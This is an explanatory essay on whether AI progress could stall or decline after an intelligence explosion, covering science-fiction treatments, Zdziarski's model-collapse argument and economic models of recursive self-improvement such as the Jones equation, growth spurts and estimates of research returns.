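# Could a superintelligence run out of innovation? Why AI progress might stall or decline after a surge

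## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including the research that produces better AI. Most people who expect such a system also expect it to keep inventing. A minority think it would progress rapidly and then stall, or perhaps even lose some of its abilities. They usually argue that the system learned everything from people, so it would have nothing left to work with once it had used up what they gave it. Science fiction writers have told versions of this story for a century, and recently it has also appeared as a forecast about real AI companies.

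### Machines that copy

One version of the claim comes from *Otherworld*, an American television series that CBS broadcast for eight episodes in early 1985. It follows the Sterlings, a family who enter the Great Pyramid of Giza and come out on another world. In the first episode they reach a province of androids. Humans had built robots there to work in mines too radioactive for people to stay in for long, and the robots then improved themselves until they were close to human. Their insults are still basic, such as "get your unit checked!" In *The AI Learning Plateau*, an essay on his personal website, Jonathan Zdziarski (2025) recalls a scene in which the mother, June, finds only cans labelled "Meat" and "Good Food" at the grocery store. He takes the cans as a sign that the androids had copied the surface of human life and could get no further, because they lacked the connection with humanity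 that creativity needs.

His is not the only possible reading of the episode. Much of the plot is about the androids' struggle for freedom under a government that can search their memories. The episode also includes a population of mining robots that rebuilt itself into near-humans, which fits poorly with the idea that machines cannot improve.

The android city is one of many fictional examples of this idea, which has no single source. The *Creative Sterility* entry on TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of storytelling devices, lists dozens of characters who cannot create. In the *TRON* films, the ruling programs can repurpose old programs but cannot write new ones. A hologram girl in the television film *Pixel Perfect* tries to write a song but can only stitch together lines from other people's songs. In the anime *Vivy*, AIs are unable to make new things, so it matters a great deal to the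 plot when one of them writes a song.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which had its premiere in 1921 and gave English the word "robot", comes nearer to the full claim. Čapek's robots do the world's work but have no original thoughts. They rebel and kill every human except Alquist, a builder. By then one of the human characters has burned the formula for making robots, and the robots cannot work it out for themselves. Their government begs Alquist to rediscover it, and he makes little progress, since he knows too little biochemistry. So here is a machine society that destroyed its only source of ideas and then needed one more idea. (Čapek does leave some hope at the end, when two of the robots fall in love.)

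Vernor Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) has a different kind of ceiling. The novelist Jo Walton, in *A Finite Future* (2011), describes its setting as a universe where technological progress turns out to be finite. Its interstellar traders have ramscoop starships and cold sleep, and will never have much more. They patch and recombine software accumulated over thousands of years, and one of their professions is "programmer-archaeologist". Their name for technologies that never worked out is the Failed Dreams, which include artificial intelligence and the automatic translation of human languages, though such translation has since become routine in the real world.

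The limit comes from the physics of the traders' region of the galaxy, not from a lack of imagination. In Vinge's earlier novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), superhuman minds flourish further out. The traders cannot discover this, so they mistake a local limit for a universal one. The alien Spiders, whose planet they are orbiting, make the opposite mistake. They are in the middle of a technological explosion and expect it to continue because they have not yet run into the limits.

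In contrast, the superintelligence in *Requiem for an Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2026 story by the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski, shuts down because it stops wanting anything, not because it runs out of ideas. The hero, Elliot Pryce, is a battery magnate who uploads his mind into computers, buys up the world's power plants and chip factories, and destroys every rival superintelligence. Expansion through the solar system brings diminishing returns, but these physical limits don't cause his end. He keeps proving theorems that no human language could state elegantly, and what he could do if he cared to is still at its peak on his last day. After losing all desire, he considers creating an equal for company, calculates that it would probably attack him, and eventually switches himself off.

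### What the stories are worth as evidence

These machines stop for different reasons. The androids and Čapek's robots lack something in the mind, Vinge's traders face a limit in the world, and Pryce has lost his motive. TV Tropes draws part of this distinction in discussing ancient alien races with oddly modest technology. It says writers usually explain them either as creatively stagnant or as having reached a limit that nobody could pass. Zdziarski's explanation is creative stagnation alone. Someone could reject it and still think that physics or the cost of research will stop a superintelligence.

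The number of such stories is weak evidence for the claim, because writers have their own reasons to hold machines back. Vinge is the clearest case. He believed that superhuman AI was coming soon. According to Walton, he therefore had to put a ceiling into his fiction to prevent superintelligence, so that he could write about people having adventures in spaceships. The sterile robot also gives human characters something to be proud of, which offsets the robot's greater strength and speed.

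In Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, superhuman minds called Powers fade out after about ten years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, objected to this in a November 1996 email, *Re: Zones of Thought* (Yudkowsky, 1996). He argued that a genuine Power would not fade out, and that Vinge could no more portray one realistically than an amoeba could portray a human being. But if no novelist can say how such a mind would behave, Yudkowsky's confidence that it would not fade is also hard to justify.

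According to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*, an entry on stories about runaway technological acceleration, writers usually expect a kind of transcendence, in which the new minds pass beyond human understanding. Burnout is not the standard ending, and some stories even reverse Zdziarski's picture. In Brian Aldiss's *Neanderthal Planet*, the machines that run Manhattan still speak English, take human names and have human-like bodies. They advance only after they drop this inheritance, which the story's human narrator comes to think was holding them back.

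### The argument behind the cans

Zdziarski uses the television episode as an illustration, but his argument doesn't depend on it. His argument is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text.

1. What an AI system produces depends on what it learned from, and today's systems have already consumed nearly every human work.
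2. Companies, looking for profit, replace creative workers with AI or put AI between those workers and the public.
3. People therefore produce far less new material that is useful for training.
4. AI developers fall back on what their own and other companies' systems have produced. Each generation learns from the errors of the one before, until the result is a hallucination of a hallucination. ("Hallucination" is the usual word for a confident falsehood from a language model.)
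5. Every company that made the switch gets the same bland output, and innovation stops.
6. If AI does reach a "singularity", a severe drop in learning follows. Performance levels off and eventually falls, as the system evolves without further human input.

He expects that either a financial collapse will force companies to abandon AI and hire creative people again, or the public will get used to the cultural equivalent of canned meat. He thinks a bit of both is more likely.

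Several of these steps describe real possibilities. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the loss of variety and accuracy when they train models repeatedly on the output of earlier models. But Zdziarski calls the outcome "mathematically inevitable" and offers no mathematics. Two of the inferences connecting the steps also look weak, even before considering the evidence.

Zdziarski himself foresees an ending in which AI output becomes bland enough that firms with human staff gain a significant advantage. If that happens, firms will hire people, those people will make new things, and the supply of human data will recover. This describes a cycle, and Zdziarski partly acknowledges this when he writes that AI will probably "winter", but possibly only in cycles. For the decline to be permanent, something would have to prevent the recovery, and the only candidate he offers is that the public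 gets used to worse work.

The other weak point is the move from step five to step six. The first five steps are about systems that imitate, but step six is about a system that has gone past human level. Zdziarski assumes that this system would still depend on human examples and doesn't say why. A student needs a teacher's worked examples only for a while, and people disagree about whether AI systems will always need them.

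### Good's argument for an explosion

The classic argument for the opposite conclusion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could. That machine could design a still better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. The process he described is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more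 of that research.

Good and Zdziarski both picture a world in which people largely stop inventing. Good thinks this would not harm progress, because machines would have taken over the work, but Zdziarski thinks progress would end, because the machines had depended on human invention all along.

In a passage from his paper collected on the website organism.earth, Good remarks that the computers of his day were better than people at fast, accurate routine calculation, while people were ahead in imagination. But his definition covers *all* intellectual activities, so a machine counts as ultraintelligent only once it no longer trails people in imagination. An android that can stock a shop but cannot think of a second kind of food does not meet the definition, so it is not a counterexample to Good's claim.

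Anyone defending the claim must therefore choose between two versions of it. In the first, AI systems become superhuman at many tasks but never learn to invent, so they stall short of superintelligence. In the second, they become superintelligent, which includes being able to invent, and later run out of things to discover. Zdziarski's conclusion is about a system that has passed the singularity, but nearly all of his reasons concern systems that have not learned to invent. Showing that an inventive machine would also run out of innovations requires different reasons, such as discoveries getting harder to find or a shortage of chips for testing them.

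Even if a machine could design a better one, Good's argument does not show how much better it would be, how long the work would take, or whether the next improvement would be as easy to find. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a long later paper by Yudkowsky, quotes Good's paragraph and recasts the issue as one of growth rates, meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky presents this as an open problem. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The missed date does not refute his reasoning, but it is a reminder that the argument gives no timescale.

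### Slowdown, plateau and decline

People who say that AI will "stall" or "hit a wall" can mean several things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. All of them concern capability, which here means the difficulty and range of the tasks an AI system can complete.

In a slowdown, capability keeps rising but at a falling rate. In a plateau, it stops rising, or rises too little to matter, for years. A few quiet months between product releases would not count as a plateau. In a decline, capability falls below a level that AI had already reached.

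A slowdown can be the early part of a plateau, but progress can also keep slowing without ever reaching a limit. Suppose that capability had a simple score, now at 100, and that the next two years add 50 points and then 25. If each year's gain is half the one before, the following years add 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, and the score never passes 200. But suppose the gain is instead 50 divided by the number of the year, which gives 50, 25, about 16.7 and then 12.5. These gains also shrink every year, but their sum has no upper limit. The score passes 200 in the fourth year and would eventually pass any number, though more and more slowly. Because the two cases are identical for the first two years, an observer with only that data could confidently report a slowdown but could not tell whether a ceiling lay ahead.

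Decline is harder to bring about than either, because software does not wear out. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and a copy works as well as the original. If a company's next model turns out worse, it can keep running the old one. This is a serious problem for the last step of Zdziarski's argument, because bad training data would spoil only new models. For a real decline, people might have to lose the files or the knowledge of how to make them, as Čapek's robots lost their formula, run short of the chips and electricity needed for the best systems, or switch those systems off. A milder decline would fit Zdziarski's argument better. If nobody could train a good replacement, an old model would become less useful as the world changed and its knowledge went out of date.

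Losing a lead is different from any of this, because a lead is a comparison between competitors. If a company's models go from a year ahead of its nearest rival's to three months ahead over two years, the company has lost most of its lead, even if its models improved the whole time. Progress can also stall without changing who leads, if every company stalls at once. A loss of funding is different too, because existing models would remain even if an "AI winter" of the kind that Zdziarski predicts, with investors fleeing and firms cancelling contracts, could slow research badly.

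### The four inputs to AI progress

How likely these outcomes are depends on the four main inputs to AI progress: compute, data, algorithms and research labour. The easiest way to understand them is to look at how developers build a model.

A modern AI model is a huge collection of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. At first the numbers are random, and so is the output. During training, a computer gives the model a piece of text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the real word a more likely guess. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later, developers give the model tasks, such as math or programming problems, and reinforce whatever led to good results.

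All that adjusting is arithmetic, done by specialised chips. Compute is the computing power developers use to train models, run them, and test research ideas. These uses compete for the same chips, so a company that uses more of them to serve customers has fewer left for experiments. Adding compute takes time because it requires more chips, and therefore more factories, data centres and electricity.

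The model learns from data, most of which began as human work, such as books, websites, computer code, pictures and recorded speech. Developers also use synthetic data, which AI systems produce, and tasks whose answers a computer can check, so the model can learn from its own successes and failures rather than from human examples. Zdziarski's argument is about the data that humans make.

Algorithms are the methods for arranging the numbers inside the model, adjusting them, and choosing the order in which to present the data. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute is needed to reach a given capability. If a new method gets the same result from half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The developer can then use less compute or, more commonly, use the same amount to build a stronger model.

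Research labour is the work of thinking up better methods, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Until recently, people did all of it. Good's feedback loop arises when a sufficiently capable model does some of this work, because the product of AI research then becomes one of its inputs.

The inputs can partly substitute for one another. A developer short of fresh text might use more compute to make and check synthetic data, or look for an algorithm that learns more from each page. An input becomes a bottleneck when adding more of the others helps little without it. Zdziarski claims that new human data is a bottleneck and will remain one however capable the machines become. Vinge (2005) considered a different bottleneck, human research labour. *Talk for USENIX'05*, his notes for a talk to computer engineers, sketches a future called "Legacy Software Forever", in which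 exponential growth in hardware levels off, perhaps because the hardware people run out of inventiveness or the software people cannot manage complexity above a certain limit.

In his November 2025 essay, Zdziarski judged that AI was not close to humans in either creativity or intelligence. As of December 2026, the strongest models, working alone or in large teams, often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has settled several famous open problems in mathematics. It also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing part of their research.

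## Why might self-improvement slow down instead of running away?

Most economists who model research think self-improving AI might or might not cause an intelligence explosion, whereas Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be one once machines could design better machines. Each round of self-improvement would add more or better AI researchers, but further improvements would be harder to find because the easy ones go first. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty and slows if the difficulty grows faster, even though the machines are still getting better at research. Economists and AI researchers have recently applied a standard 1990s model of innovation to AI to find the threshold between these two outcomes.

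### Ideas get harder to find

The best evidence that progress gets harder comes from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with the progress it produced in a range of industries, products and firms. Everywhere they looked, effort was rising substantially and its productivity was falling sharply. Their main example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. The doublings continued for decades, but by the time of the study each one took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

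AI research has had easy gains too, and some of them are gone. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples. Developers improved models by removing duplicate text from the web pages used for training. They also got more out of the same compute by correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learned from. Developers can't make either improvement again, so the next gain of that size has to come from somewhere less obvious.

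*Draft for comment*, an essay on an online forum about technological progress, argues that progress doesn't have to slow to a halt as new ideas get harder to find. Chips, for example, improved steadily because the industry kept adding researchers. A workforce of fixed size would make slower and slower progress, which is a problem for a field that runs out of people to hire, but AI might be able to supply its own researchers.

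### The Jones equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research effort turns into better technology. Most economic models of self-improving AI start from it:

rate of improvement of A = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency. R is research effort, which until recently meant the number of human researchers. δ (delta) is a constant that converts effort into progress. It affects how fast progress happens, but not whether it speeds up or slows down.

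That depends on the two exponents. λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they are only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

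growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

If research effort is fixed and β is 1, every doubling of A halves the percentage growth rate, for example from 50% a year to 25%. If β is 2, every doubling cuts the rate to a quarter of its previous level. A team of constant size could keep up constant percentage growth only if β were zero, and Bloom and colleagues found no β close to zero in the industries they studied.

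A growing team can keep the growth rate constant if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as R. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work done so far) doubles. If r is 3, doubling cumulative research doubles efficiency three times. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises by only half a doubling, or about 41%.

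Ideas can get harder to find even in a field where r is well above 1. Chips are the textbook case of falling research productivity, yet *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the recent r for chip technology at about 5, counting all research inputs. The finding that ideas get harder to find therefore shows that β is above zero, but not that r is below 1, which a slowdown in self-improving AI would require.

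### When AI does the research

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If progress still kept speeding up, the acceleration would be self-sustaining. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion when better software alone drives it.

The difference from the human case is that R now depends on A. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to A. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put this into the Jones equation. Replacing R with A, and folding the fixed quantities into a new constant c, gives:

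growth rate of A = c × A^λ / A^β = c × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. If the two are equal, r is 1 and A keeps growing at the same percentage rate. If λ is smaller, r is below 1 and the growth rate falls with each doubling, although A keeps rising.

The step from A to R is the weakest. Counting a doubling of efficiency as a doubling of the workforce is fair when the same compute can then run twice as many AI researchers. When the gain is instead a smarter model from the same training compute, it is much less clear how many extra researchers that equals, and Chan and colleagues concede that assuming proportionality may be questionable in this case. Tadepalli objects to counting researchers in interchangeable units at all, because doing so implies that some number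 of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If quality matters that much, a million more copies of a mediocre AI researcher might add little, and a better one might add far more than the equation allows.

Economists have checked this kind of model against technologies that improved by a few percent a year. Software would improve many times faster than that in an intelligence explosion, so the model may not apply.

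### Three sets of doubling times

The table shows how much the length of each doubling of A, in months, depends on r when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Third doubling | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| Fourth doubling | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| A after ten years, compared with the start | beyond any limit | 1,024 times | 11 times |

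With r at 2, β is 0.5, and each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 12 / (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months, so in the model A passes every finite number before then.

Nothing real does that. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually drop below 1 as AI runs into computational and physical limits. Davidson and colleagues describe any acceleration as part of an S-curve, which climbs faster and faster and then levels off. Even those who expect an explosion expect it to end, so the disagreement is about how far A would rise first.

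Davidson and colleagues use the human population as an example of acceleration. It was about 200 million two thousand years ago, and its successive doublings took roughly 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land and think of better ways to farm it. The acceleration has since ended because people chose to have fewer children as they got richer, not because the planet ran out of room. Extra output stopped turning into extra people. An AI company could similarly break its own feedback loop by using its efficiency gains to serve more customers instead of running more AI researchers.

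With r at 0.5, β is 2 and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The powers of A in the equation cancel, so A grows by the same amount every year, from 1 at the start to 2 after one year and 11 after ten. Annual growth falls from 100% in the first year to 10% in the tenth. Someone expecting the 1,024 in the next column would probably say that AI had stalled, but developers would need only an eleventh of the compute they needed at the start. Davidson and colleagues cite 0.5 to 2 as a reasonable range for r in AI software, which is the same range the table covers.

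All three columns assume a fixed stock of chips, which biases them against runaway growth, because better AI earns money that can buy more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model this economic feedback loop, along with the help that research in one sector gives to research in others. Growth becomes explosive in their model if the loops together outweigh the diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years, meaning that the model's quantities go to infinity.

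### What it would take to stop, or to go backwards

Low returns are enough to cause a slowdown. If r were only 0.25, with λ still at 1, the doublings would take one year, then eight, then 64. People living through the eight-year doubling might reasonably call it a plateau, but A would still be rising and would have no ceiling. For A to level off completely, the model must also include either an upper limit on efficiency or a necessary part of the AI system that never improves.

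A fixed input to the *research* would stop progress from accelerating, but progress would continue. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider the case where AI researchers need compute for experiments and can make up for only so much of a shortage by thinking harder. If the supply of chips is fixed, research effort, R, has a maximum. Once R reaches that maximum, the equation is the same as for a human team of constant size, and A keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

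The equation can't make A fall. If all research stopped, R would be zero and A would stay constant. So A could fall only through something the equation leaves out, such as the loss of files, know-how or chips described earlier.

### Growth spurts

A surge could also end without a general shortage of ideas, if AI is good at improving some parts of an AI system and bad at improving others. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think such unevenness is very likely. They call the result a growth spurt, a temporary acceleration that ends when a part of the process that AI does not improve limits further progress.

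Suppose that building a model takes two processes, both necessary, whose compute costs add up. Efficiency is the inverse of cost, so the overall efficiency A is related to the efficiencies of the two processes, A1 and A2, by:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Suppose each process uses 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Doubling the second process's efficiency, A2, cuts its compute use to 25 units and the total from 100 to 75, so overall efficiency rises by a third. Doubling A2 again cuts the total to 62.5 and raises overall efficiency by 20%, and a third doubling raises it by 11%. However much A2 improves, the first process still uses 50 units, so overall efficiency can never more than double.

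That surge is weak. A dramatic one requires AI to be able to improve nearly everything. In the r = 2 case, if the number of AI researchers still rises in proportion to overall efficiency but 1% of the original compute goes to a process that AI cannot improve, the doublings of A take the following numbers of months.

| Doubling of A | AI improves everything | AI improves all but 1% |
|---|---|---|
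| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Third | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Fifth | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Sixth | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Seventh | 1.5 | never |

For the first three doublings the columns are almost the same, and with real, noisy data nobody could tell them apart. In the right-hand column, A is 32 times its starting level after three years and 64 times after three and a half. It takes another three years to reach 99 times, and it never reaches 100. During those last three years, the part that AI can improve becomes more than fifty times as efficient, but overall efficiency rises by only about half.

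The plateau in this example comes from holding fixed the 1% that AI can't improve. In reality, human researchers would probably keep improving it at their own pace, so after a growth spurt, overall progress would return to roughly its old speed, but from a much higher level. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the spurt stalls unless AI also begins to speed up work on the bottleneck. Growth could also take off again, because the AI at the end of a spurt would be much stronger than the AI that couldn't improve the bottleneck at the beginning.

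They suspect that the neglected parts would be those where testing an idea takes a lot of computing power. Checking whether a change makes a finished model run faster takes fairly little, but checking whether a new architecture (the model's basic design) is better can require training a large model from scratch. A spurt could also end because the part that AI improves has little room for improvement. If a piece of low-level code already runs at half the chip's theoretical maximum speed, further research can at most double its speed.

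The same arithmetic applies to the research process. If AI does nine weeks of a ten-week project instantly, but the last week still needs a person, the project goes only ten times faster. Benjamin Jones (2025), another economist, therefore treats AI's effect on a research field as depending on the strength of the field's bottlenecks, as well as on how many of the tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them.

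Progress could also speed up in AI research but not elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow ones, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while broad capabilities did not, perhaps because they depended on data that better algorithms could not replace. Most people outside the AI companies would then see little effect from the acceleration.

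### Picking the low apples

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) presents a model in which a smaller burnout follows each new generation of AI. It compares an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. A person is slower but can reach the whole tree.

Suppose a robot can reach 60 of 100 apples and a person can reach all of them. For each $1,000 spent, the robot picks 90% of the apples it can still reach, while the person picks 20% of all the apples that remain. The first $1,000 leaves 46 apples if spent on the robot and 80 if spent on the person. After $4,000 they are nearly level, with 40 apples left for the robot and 41 for the person. After $5,000 the person has only 33 left, while the robot is stuck at 40 however much more is spent on it. This is why one agent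 can match a human researcher on a given problem while two agents fall well short of two humans.

The cheapest plan is to use the robot until its returns drop to the person's, then go back to paying the person. The robot leaves fewer apples but doesn't make the person faster. In this model, each generation of AI gives a one-time jump, and progress then returns to its earlier pace until a new generation can reach higher apples, whereas in the models based on the Jones equation, better AI changes the rate of progress.

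A series of jumps could still become self-sustaining. Cunningham and Shetty measure an agent's reach by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The jumps would sustain themselves if each doubling of the time horizon let agents find improvements that more than double the next generation's time horizon. That depends on how many fairly simple improvements are left, compared with those that need a deep idea.

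Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that the apple-tree analogy exaggerates the stops and starts. Developers release models often enough to blur the jumps together, AI also helps human researchers work faster, and a human discovery can make further discoveries possible for AI. Even if progress is smoother than the analogy suggests, a rapid gain from a new kind of AI researcher may be weak evidence of how long the gain will last.

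### The time each round takes

Training time could also slow progress in the r = 2 case. The 13th doubling takes less than six days and the 21st takes under nine hours, but large training runs can currently take three months or more. The Jones equation ignores this delay because it treats progress as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped to find the next one.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, replaces the continuous process with rounds. In each round, AI systems develop an improvement, put it into practice, and only then use it to look for the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He shows that A can run away in the strict sense, passing every finite level by some fixed date, only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β. It crosses 1 at the same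 point as λ/β.)

Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A can pass every finite level by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds finish before then. This is possible if the rounds shorten quickly enough. Rounds of 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, each half as long as the last, all fit into two years. But rounds of 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, where each length is 12 months divided by the round's number, do not shorten quickly enough. The first 100 take about five years, the first 1,000 take about seven and a half, and there is no date by which infinitely many have finished.

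If infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, A can reach infinity in that time even when each round adds very little, so long as the gains add up without limit. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, A grows by an absurdly large and ever-increasing factor each round, but the generation time shrinks only as 1/n, where n is the number of the round, so A never reaches infinity in a finite time. In the second, round n adds only 1/n to A, but the generation time shrinks very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and A reaches infinity in a finite time.

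This result is about infinity, so it can mislead anyone who wants to know how fast AI might improve in practice. If the first round in the second case took a year, the infinite point would be about a century away. A would start at 1, gain only about 1 a year at first, and be near 70 after fifty years. By contrast, the first case, which never "runs away", would pass any level anyone cares about within a few rounds. Ord warns that growth without an infinite point could still be dangerously fast.

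A minimum time for each generation of improvement, which Ord thinks very likely, matters more in practice. An AI system can already rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools account for only a small part of its capability, and the gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same. Improving the main training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Developers might avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model or by making training cheaper, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either could go.

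If rounds stop getting shorter and each one raises A by the same percentage, the growth rate stops rising and A grows exponentially, possibly very fast. With a round every month and a 50% gain from each, A would rise about 130-fold a year. Ord finds this pattern plausible and expects progress to come in phases. It would start at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortens the rounds, continue for a while at a fast but constant growth rate, and level off as A nears some limit.

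Whether growth runs away depends on the whole future course of the process, so measuring r over a few years cannot confirm it or rule it out. Ord suggests also tracking how generation times change, and says it may be good policy to require the leading AI companies to report these times.

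## Are the returns to AI research high enough to sustain acceleration?

Most published estimates of r for AI software are a little above 1, the value that separates acceleration from slowdown, but most of their error ranges extend below 1. The record of AI research therefore doesn't settle whether AI could keep speeding up its own improvement. Other researchers have tried to measure how strong this feedback loop was in 2026, when people still did much of the research. They found it too weak to sustain itself, though probably getting stronger.

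### Counting doublings

Researchers can't observe λ or β directly, but they can estimate the ratio of the two, r, from growth rates. For example, if efficiency has been doubling every six months and the research workforce every year, r is 2.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took this approach in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected measurements of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed result had fallen. In image recognition, running a system took one eighteenth as much compute in 2017 as in 2012, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Training efficiency doubled every four to six months in machine translation and every 25 days in the video game Dota. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every eight months, and the amount of text a model could process per dollar doubled about every 3.6 months. The eight-month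 estimate is probably too long because it leaves out improvements developers make after the main training run. The 3.6-month estimate is probably too short because it includes the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They settled on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running efficiency.

They also looked at algorithms outside AI, where progress was much less even. For problems with very large datasets, close to half of the classes of algorithm had barely improved in several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency in under a year on average. So plateaus in software do happen, at least for single problems. (Some of those algorithms may already have been close to the best possible.)

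They compared the AI figures with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, so r was probably above 1. Tadepalli gives their range as 1 to 4 and lists it alongside several other estimates. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied computer chess, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) studied computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) studied both vision and language models.

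| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Several AI fields | none | 1 to 4 | Forethought |
| AI software, mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |

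Language models are the most relevant field and the only one whose central estimate has a range entirely above 1. The differences in the table compound with each doubling of efficiency. If λ is 1, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last at the chess figure, and about 28% less time at the language-model figure. After ten doublings, the next one would take four times as long as the first in the chess case and about a twenty-sixth as long in the language-model case. Even in the chess case, AI would by then need only about a thousandth of the compute it needed at the start.

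### More tasks and cheaper work

Most of these estimates treat AI research as one kind of work and assume that AI does all of it. Tadepalli drops both assumptions. In his model, research consists of many tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for neglecting another. AI progress improves both capability, which is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much AI gets done per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. "Capability" is narrower here than in normal usage, because a model getting better at a task it could already do counts as efficiency.

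The table below applies his formula, with his baseline settings, to a lab with a fixed human staff. It shows the lab's research output as a multiple of what the staff could produce alone, and it measures AI labour by the number of human researchers it equals on the tasks that AI can do.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | AI labour 100 times human labour | Unlimited AI labour |
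|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | about 134,000 |

Large gains in output require both more AI labour and AI that can do more of the tasks. If AI can do only half the tasks, ten times as much AI labour raises output from 4.3 to just 5.5, because people still have to do the other half. If AI labour stays at ten times human labour, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing to output, because the same labour has to cover more tasks.

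With a fixed stock of chips, AI labour grows only if output per unit of compute improves. Each of the two kinds of improvement therefore has its own version of r, and acceleration continues only if both values are above 1. In the long run, the lower value determines the rate of progress. If it is below 1, progress slows but never stops, as in the Jones equation.

For output per unit of compute, Tadepalli used the same method as the earlier studies but gave most weight to the cost of running models, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff at the leading companies about 2.4-fold. These rates give a return of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

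The share of tasks that AI can do is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli inferred its growth from the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. These had doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributed 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more training compute, which would not increase in a software intelligence explosion. Using data on how long various tasks take people, he estimated that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

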